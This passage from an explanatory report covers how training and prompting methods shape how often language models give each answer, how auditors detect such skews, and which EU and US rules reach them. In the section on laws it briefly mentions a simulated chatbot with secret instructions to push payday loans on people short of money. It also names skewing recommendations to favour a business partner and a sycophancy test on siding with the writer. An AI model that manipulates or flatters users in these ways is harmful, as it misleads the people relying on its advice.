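These gains don't require proportional shares. In one example, the DPO model kept naming the doctor in its stories Amelia, while soft preference learning with α at twice β produced different names. With β = 0.1, this setting matches the second row of the table, where a view held by 20% of raters would still appear in only one answer in a thousand. Raters hardly care what a doctor in a story is called, so names become varied at a much lower α than minority opinions need to reappear.

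### Evening out the rewards of good answers

Soft preference learning aims at the raters' shares, whereas mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) aims at equal shares among good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues designed it for cases in which two answers earn the same reward but the starting model strongly favours one. The developer chooses a reward above which an answer counts as good. In each batch of sampled answers, the method finds the good answer z that was most probable under the starting model, and gives every good answer y the reward

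R(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Rarer answers therefore get a larger bonus. In the earlier example, ordinary training leaves two equally good products with 95% and 5% of recommendations because the starting model made one 19 times as likely as the other. If both have a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, MARA raises the rarer product's reward to about 1.29, and perfect training then splits the recommendations evenly.

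The same algebra can produce other splits. Adding a further 0.085 to one product's reward would give it 70% of the recommendations instead of 50%. A developer could use this to match survey shares or to favour a business partner.

The method has two drawbacks for recommendations. It ignores differences in quality above the threshold, so a product that barely passes gets as many recommendations as the best one. It also makes texts equally likely, rather than the answers they express. If 35 good texts recommend one product and 7 recommend another, the first product gets 83% of the recommendations. To make the products equally likely, a developer would have to group the texts by answer first.

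GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split.

The results were weaker for open-ended requests. On creative prompts, Qwen3-1.7B gave about 3.9 functionally different answers per prompt after ordinary training, and 4.1 and 4.6 after training with two versions of MARA. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the larger gain is clear. Embedding diversity didn't improve, but a separate reward model scored MARA's answers higher.

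### Training on the shares themselves

If a developer has survey data, the most direct method is to fine-tune the model on the share of people who chose each answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (October 2026) did this with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and about 1,500 questions that Pew had asked Americans. The training penalty is lowest when the model's probability for each answer equals that answer's share.

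The study used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the survey. The average distance was 0.22 before tuning. Setting one temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17, and fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires already knowing the survey result.

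Training on one topic also helped with others. Training only on questions about politics, for instance, brought the model's answers about trust in institutions closer to public opinion. This matters because no survey covers everything people ask.

The survey-tuned model did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in almost all of 15 randomly chosen subjects. Its free-form answers showed no visible change. A separate copy, tuned on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, lost creative ability instead. It left about one story in three unfinished and often told the set-up of a joke without the punchline. The model had probably learned to stop early because the game-show answers were a few words long.

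*Sample What You Say* trains a model to draw from whatever distribution the prompt states. The model answers each prompt 64 times, and each answer earns

2 × (target share of that answer − its share among the other 63 answers)

If the target is 70% A and 30% B but the model gives A 90% of the time, each A gets a reward of about −0.4 and each B about +0.4, so training makes B more common. The table compares this method with others on 100 targets from five families of distributions that were not used in training. The error is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target, beyond the share expected from chance alone.

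| Method, on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Error | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the shares | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Rewards for under-produced answers | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the error almost as much as the rewards did, but it badly damaged the model's other abilities. Even the rewards left nearly two thirds of the original error on these unfamiliar distributions.

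Results were much better on opinion questions. After the researchers trained the model on international survey questions, with each country's shares written in the prompt, the error on new questions fell to 0.03, compared with 0.25 for the best of four temperatures. The training also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points. It lets the model draw answers in the right proportions, but somebody still has to supply those proportions.

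### Asking for the odds, then drawing

Verbalized sampling needs no training. The prompt asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and software then draws one. Zhang and colleagues argue that this avoids much of the narrowing because the most typical reply to "tell me a joke" is one famous joke, while the most typical list of five contains five different jokes.

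In creative writing, the method reportedly produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as an ordinary prompt, and human judges rated its output 25.7% higher. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models tended to gain more, and factual accuracy and safety did not decline.

Asking for a list may account for much of the gain from verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid answers, and adding probabilities lowered this to 87.2%. With Llama 8B, adding probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%. The probabilities are still useful if the developer wants some answers to appear more often than others, because a plain list doesn't show how often to use each one.

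In *Sample What You Say*, the method lowered the small model's error only from 0.589 to 0.518. The model could usually name the type of distribution and its settings, but the probabilities it wrote out were badly wrong.

Verbalized sampling also takes more computation, since the model writes several answers for each one the user sees. Zhang and colleagues found that quality drops if the list is too long, so they usually asked for about five items. A product that the model never lists still gets no recommendations, even if the draw from the list is fair.

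### Are the stated shares stable and accurate?

For opinions, drawing from stated probabilities works only if the model states them correctly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested this with GPT-4o on 100 Pew questions. When the model estimated what share of the population would give each answer, 22% of the answers would have had to change to match the survey, compared with 46% when it answered as 100 simulated people, one at a time. The stated shares were still closer to the survey on the 25 questions where they were least accurate, with 34% of answers needing to change, compared with 49% for the simulated people.

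An older test found the reverse. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, asked GPT-3.5 whether texts were abusive or offensive and compared its answers with those of human annotators. On tweets about Brexit, its stated shares were off by 36 points on average, while ten sampled answers at temperature 2 were off by only 12. The annotators were unanimous on 69% of these tweets. Repeated sampling tends to give the same answer every time, which is correct when people are unanimous, whereas the stated shares often implied disagreement where there was none. Stated shares may therefore help most on questions that divide people.

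Stable answers can look more reliable than they are. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models for the probabilities that a described traveller would fly to each of 300 American airports. When they repeated the question to the same model, the destinations it rated most likely soon stopped changing, but these destinations differed between models. Llama's 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions gave the same top destination for only 30% of travellers, and the 8-billion and 70-billion versions did so for 5%.

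Huang and colleagues had no data on real travellers, so they can't say which model was most accurate. But two models that consistently give different shares for the same people can't both be right. A developer who checks only that a model gives the same figures each time could therefore adopt a precise but wrong target.

### Building a public from simulated groups

*Demographic Pluralism* (September 2026), from researchers at Amazon, estimates a country's opinions without any survey answers. The method uses public statistics to form groups based on age, gender and whichever of education, religion and ethnicity a model selects as relevant to the question. The model then writes several viewpoints for each group, so that older religious women, for instance, don't all think alike. The method predicts the answer shares from each viewpoint and averages these predictions within each group, then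 across groups.

The researchers tested it on 28,763 country–question pairs, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure that is zero when two distributions match. The distance was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines models trained on text from different communities. With Qwen3-14B, for example, it fell from 0.337 to 0.276.

Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by size. The predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so weighting by size gave more influence to the less accurate predictions. This is awkward for anyone who wants both accuracy and proportional representation.

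On a separate set of questions, simulating groups worked better than fine-tuning on survey shares for three of four models. Fine-tuning was clearly better for Mistral-7B, with a distance of 0.217 against 0.292 (lower is better). But fine-tuning's results varied widely, and its distance for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.539. Simulated groups seem a reasonable choice where no survey exists, though they need many model calls for each question.

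Some simulations need an answer from each person instead of a total. For these, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* proposes varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and where the person's description appears in the prompt. With GPT-4o, this cut the error from 46% to 36% at no extra cost. It also brought the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones. Random answers wouldn't explain that change, though they could have reduced the error by being less concentrated.

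### From small models to frontier models

Researchers have tried the prompting methods on leading commercial models of their day, but the training methods only on small open ones.

| Method | Language models tested | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Soft preference learning (Slocum and colleagues) | Mistral-7B | Training the model |
| MARA (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B | Training the model |
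| Fine-tuning on survey shares (*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*) | Llama 3.2 1B | Training the model and survey data |
| Rewards for under-produced answers (*Sample What You Say*) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Training the model and stated targets |
| Simulated groups (*Demographic Pluralism*) | Four open models of up to 14 billion parameters | Token probabilities and population statistics |
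| Verbalized sampling (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and others | A prompt and a random draw |
| Stated shares and varied prompts (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*) | GPT-4o and small open models | Prompts |

Much of this pattern exists because anyone can prompt a commercial model, but only its developer can freely change how it is trained. The commercial models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so even the prompting results need repeating on current models.

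The reward methods may work poorly on a model whose answers are already very concentrated. GPT-4o, for example, never answered B when told to do so 30% of the time. If a model answers A in all 64 training samples for a prompt, every answer earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. MARA has the same limit, since it can give a bonus only to answers that appear in the batch. A developer might first have to fine-tune the model on some examples of B, or use a prompt that occasionally produces B, before the rewards could change how often B comes up.

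## How can a skew be detected, and who must answer for it?

A developer who tries to set how often a model gives each answer has to count answers to learn whether the attempt worked. Outsiders have to count them too, but they can't see how the developer trained the model, and the developer may change the model while they are counting.

### Planning an audit

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot favours one of two equally good accounting programs. Before collecting any answers, the auditor should write down the reference distribution, which here is equal shares. Someone who sees the counts first can usually find a reference that makes them look either skewed or fair. The auditor should also settle and check the counting rule early, as the miscount of EY in Żatuchin's audit showed.

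The auditor then collects many of the ways people actually ask the question. If a prompt names both programs, each should come first equally often. The auditor runs every prompt in a new session, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones, and records the date, model version, language, location, account type and settings, since any of these may change the answer.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) controlled their test conditions unusually carefully in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They used a clean browser profile for each trial and a new chat for each question, switched off memory, and kept to one network and one type of subscription per company. They also sent each question to all the systems within seconds, in case a company updated a model partway through. They could not turn off Gemini's web search, so they added an instruction not to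 use it.

Such controls show a chatbot's default answers. Many real users have memory switched on, so learning which answers they get also requires tests like the Algorithms+Elections Project's, run from users' own accounts.

### How many answers are enough?

If p₀ is the reference share and p₁ is a share the auditor wants to be able to distinguish from it, the number of independent draws needed is about

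n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a rate of 55% from 50% takes about 780 draws by this formula. Comparing two models, or one model on two dates, takes about twice as many draws from each, because chance affects both counts.

| Share to tell apart from 50% | Draws, against a fixed reference | Draws from each of two models or dates |
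|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 39,200 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,560 |
| 60% | 190 | 390 |
| 70% | 47 | 93 |

Repeating one wording 780 times gives a good estimate for that wording only. For estimating the average over all the ways people ask, answers to the same wording are partly redundant. With m repeats of each wording and a correlation ρ between answers to the same wording, n answers are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) independent ones, the same formula as for effective votes among correlated models. At ρ = 0.5, asking 80 wordings ten times each gives 800 answers, equivalent to only about 145 independent ones. Asking 780 different wordings once each would give a much better estimate of the average.

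Auditors need a separate calculation for rare answers. An answer the model gives 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of not appearing in 60 draws, so its absence doesn't show that the model never gives it. Ruling out a share of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 draws.

Many audits ask each question five times. If a brand appears in all five answers, its true inclusion rate could still be as low as 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 5%. If it never appears, the rate could be as high as 45%. A brand with a true rate of 60% will appear in at least four of the five answers about a third of the time, so a reported "80% or more" on a single question is weak evidence that the true rate is that high. Five repeats do work for averages, since 50 questions give 250 answers, enough to estimate a brand's average rate on those questions to within about 6 points.

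An auditor who tests 50 brands at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms even if the model's output is not skewed toward or against any brand. Wang and colleagues made 63 comparisons and adjusted their significance threshold to allow for this.

### The programming interface and the app

Most audits use a developer's API, an interface that lets other software send prompts to the model. It is cheap and easy to automate. The public mostly uses the app, which adds hidden instructions and may add filters, memory or web search.

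Wang and colleagues compared the apps and APIs for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. On nine standard tests, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower in the apps. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the apps and 96.9% through the APIs.

Some gaps between the app and the API were much larger. One test describes a personal conflict twice, with the blame reversed the second time, and checks whether the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28.4 points more often in the app than through the API. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.3 through the API but worse in the app, so an API audit can rank two models in the wrong order.

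The researchers then tried to make the APIs behave like the apps. Adding system prompts circulated online made the API answers about as inconsistent as the app's, but hardly changed the accuracy gap. Changing the temperature and truncation had no significant effect on accuracy.

Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each app used the same model as the matching API, so a difference in models might explain part of the gap. Their tests also didn't count brands or parties, so nobody knows how far the recommendations found in API audits differ from those app users get.

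Testing the apps directly is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, a rate at which 780 draws would take about 16 hours. Companies' terms of service may also forbid automated use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that many updates are unannounced, so a model can change while its name stays the same.

### Has the distribution changed?

An auditor can check for silent changes by comparing new answers with a stored sample of old ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the distance between two sets of answers as

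average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If a pair of identical answers counts as 1 and any other pair as 0, the first two terms are collision probabilities, and the distance equals the sum of the squared differences in the answers' shares. The distance can detect a reversal that collision probabilities alone would miss. If buyers prefer product A to B by 80 to 20 and a model recommends B over A by 80 to 20, both distributions have a collision probability of 0.68, but the distance between them is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.72. The distance between two identical distributions is zero.

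Long answers are almost never identical, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token. An auditor can test whether chance could explain the distance between two sets of answers by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the sets and counting how often a random split gives a distance at least as large.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model to save money or added a hidden watermark to its text. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released.

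They also found that light training on code detectably changed how a model continued Wikipedia articles. A developer who updates a model to improve its programming could therefore shift its product recommendations without meaning to, which is a good reason to repeat a brand audit after every update.

This distance doesn't show which answers became more common. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to models, comes closer by comparing how often each answer appears, question by question. It then combines the p-values so that a strong result on one question can still be detected. If one question in 50 gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the rest give 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005. This helps if a reseller recognises some test questions and sends only those to the advertised model.

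Honest companies also change the distribution when they choose a temperature, a truncation setting or a system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for such choices and tests whether a provider secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including one by Gao and colleagues, made the same allowance and never detected the substitution when it affected 10% of 200 requests. TokenRhythm's own method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, but never in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

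A test that ignores legitimate changes in temperature is unsuitable for detecting a skew. In the two-product example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moved about 49,000 of a million recommendations from the second product to the first. Someone checking for fraud would want to ignore that change, but it would matter to the maker of the second product.

The company's method also needs a copy of the advertised model, as does the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a copy of their main models, so auditors can only compare those models' answers with the same models' past answers. Either way, a pass is weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to resellers, warns that the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

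### Which laws reach a skew?

Most laws on advertising and consumer protection deal with false or misleading statements. A skew can consist entirely of accurate, lawful answers, so the rules that apply to a service as a whole are the most relevant.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach a skew in lawful answers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, if the skew creates a risk to society that the Act covers |
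| EU Digital Markets Act | Companies designated as gatekeepers | Only if they favour their own products |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Rarely |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses | Only if there is deception, such as a hidden payment |
| US federal procurement rules | Companies that sell language models to the government | Sometimes, for political leanings |

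The Digital Services Act has the widest reach. The European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) list the duties that follow for its search function, including risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits and access to data. The Act covers risks to elections, public health and consumer protection, among others. A company has to consider how its algorithms contribute to these risks, so a small political lean in the answers given to 159.1 million search users could count as a risk even if no single answer breaks the law.

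OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. It is unclear how far the duties will cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. The Act sets no reference distribution. OpenAI will be the first to judge which skews are risks, and may well leave out a preference for one brand of drill.

The Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products above similar ones from competitors. A company can break this rule without giving a false answer, because the rule concerns relative prominence. But it applies only to the services that the Commission lists for each gatekeeper, such as Google Search. ChatGPT's status under the Digital Services Act doesn't make OpenAI a gatekeeper. The rule also wouldn't cover a model that favours CeraVe, because the company that made the model doesn't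 sell skin cream.

The AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A 55–45 lean between two good products doesn't meet the harm condition. A chatbot with secret instructions to push payday loans on people short of money, like the one Maier and colleagues simulated, would be much closer to what the Act forbids. The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to their economic situation.

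In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that hides a payment for a recommendation, if knowing about the payment would matter to buyers. If nobody paid, the company has no payment to disclose, however large the skew. A payment that only shifts the odds is a harder case. Suppose a sponsor pays to raise its share of recommendations from 50% to 55%. Out of a million recommendations, it now gets 550,000, of which 50,000 result from the payment, but nobody can tell which ones. The sensible reading is that all 550,000 need a disclosure, because the payment made each of them more likely, but the Commission wrote its guidance with human endorsers and ordinary advertisements in mind.

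### What the US government asks of its suppliers

President Trump signed an order in July 2025 requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. He repeats its rule that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A lean a model picked up by accident from its training text would probably not break that part of the rule. Vought's instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

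The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) goes further, requiring that a supplier's system not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. "Systematically" describes a pattern over many answers, so a skew could break the contract even if it were unintended and each answer were acceptable alone. Suppliers must test for bias, recheck the system every year, correct any serious bias at their own expense and give notice of relevant changes. If they fail, the department can withhold payment. The clause doesn't apply to the department's management and operating contracts, which cover most of its national laboratories.

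The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, chose softer wording for its AI contract clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause, in effect since 19 October 2026, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and calls for reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may still run its own automated tests for bias. Suppliers have seven days to report a significant change that materially increases bias, and the main contractor is responsible for compliance even when another company built the model.

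The right to run tests may matter most. Terms of service that forbid automated questions can stop outside researchers from testing a model, but the GSA clause overrides a supplier's conflicting terms, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises Vought's instructions because they let suppliers evaluate themselves. Agencies would partly address this criticism by using their right to test.

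None of these contracts protects the public directly. A supplier could give the government a neutral version and leave its consumer app unchanged.

### What developers test themselves

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and describes the company's own test for such bias. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that the test found about 30% less bias in GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledges, however, that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias. A 30% fall on the company's own scale can't be converted into a number of users who get a different answer.

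In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality. Its test uses pairs of prompts from opposing political sides and checks whether the two replies are equally helpful. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

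A Claude model graded the replies and could have favoured Claude, but two competitors scored higher. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade the replies to a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. The scores therefore depend on the grader as well as the model.

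A model can score high on paired prompts and still have a strong skew. It might write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax, but say yes 90% of the time when someone asks whether to introduce one. The score also doesn't show which side the model favours. If 50 of 1,000 pairs fail, the model scores 95% whether it favoured the left in all 50 or each side in 25. Both companies' tests are about politics, so they wouldn't detect a preference for certain products.

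Anyone can repeat a published test, and Anthropic released its method for others to use. But outsiders can't inspect the reward model, the instructions to raters or the system that decides which model answers a request. They also can't easily confirm OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers.

Outsiders know least about the answers real users receive, because only the companies have records of millions of conversations. Each company could choose a fixed list of common questions about products, parties and policies, and publish every month how often its app gave each answer. The figures would not reveal anyone's conversations, and an outsider could check whether they were roughly right by asking each question a few hundred times.
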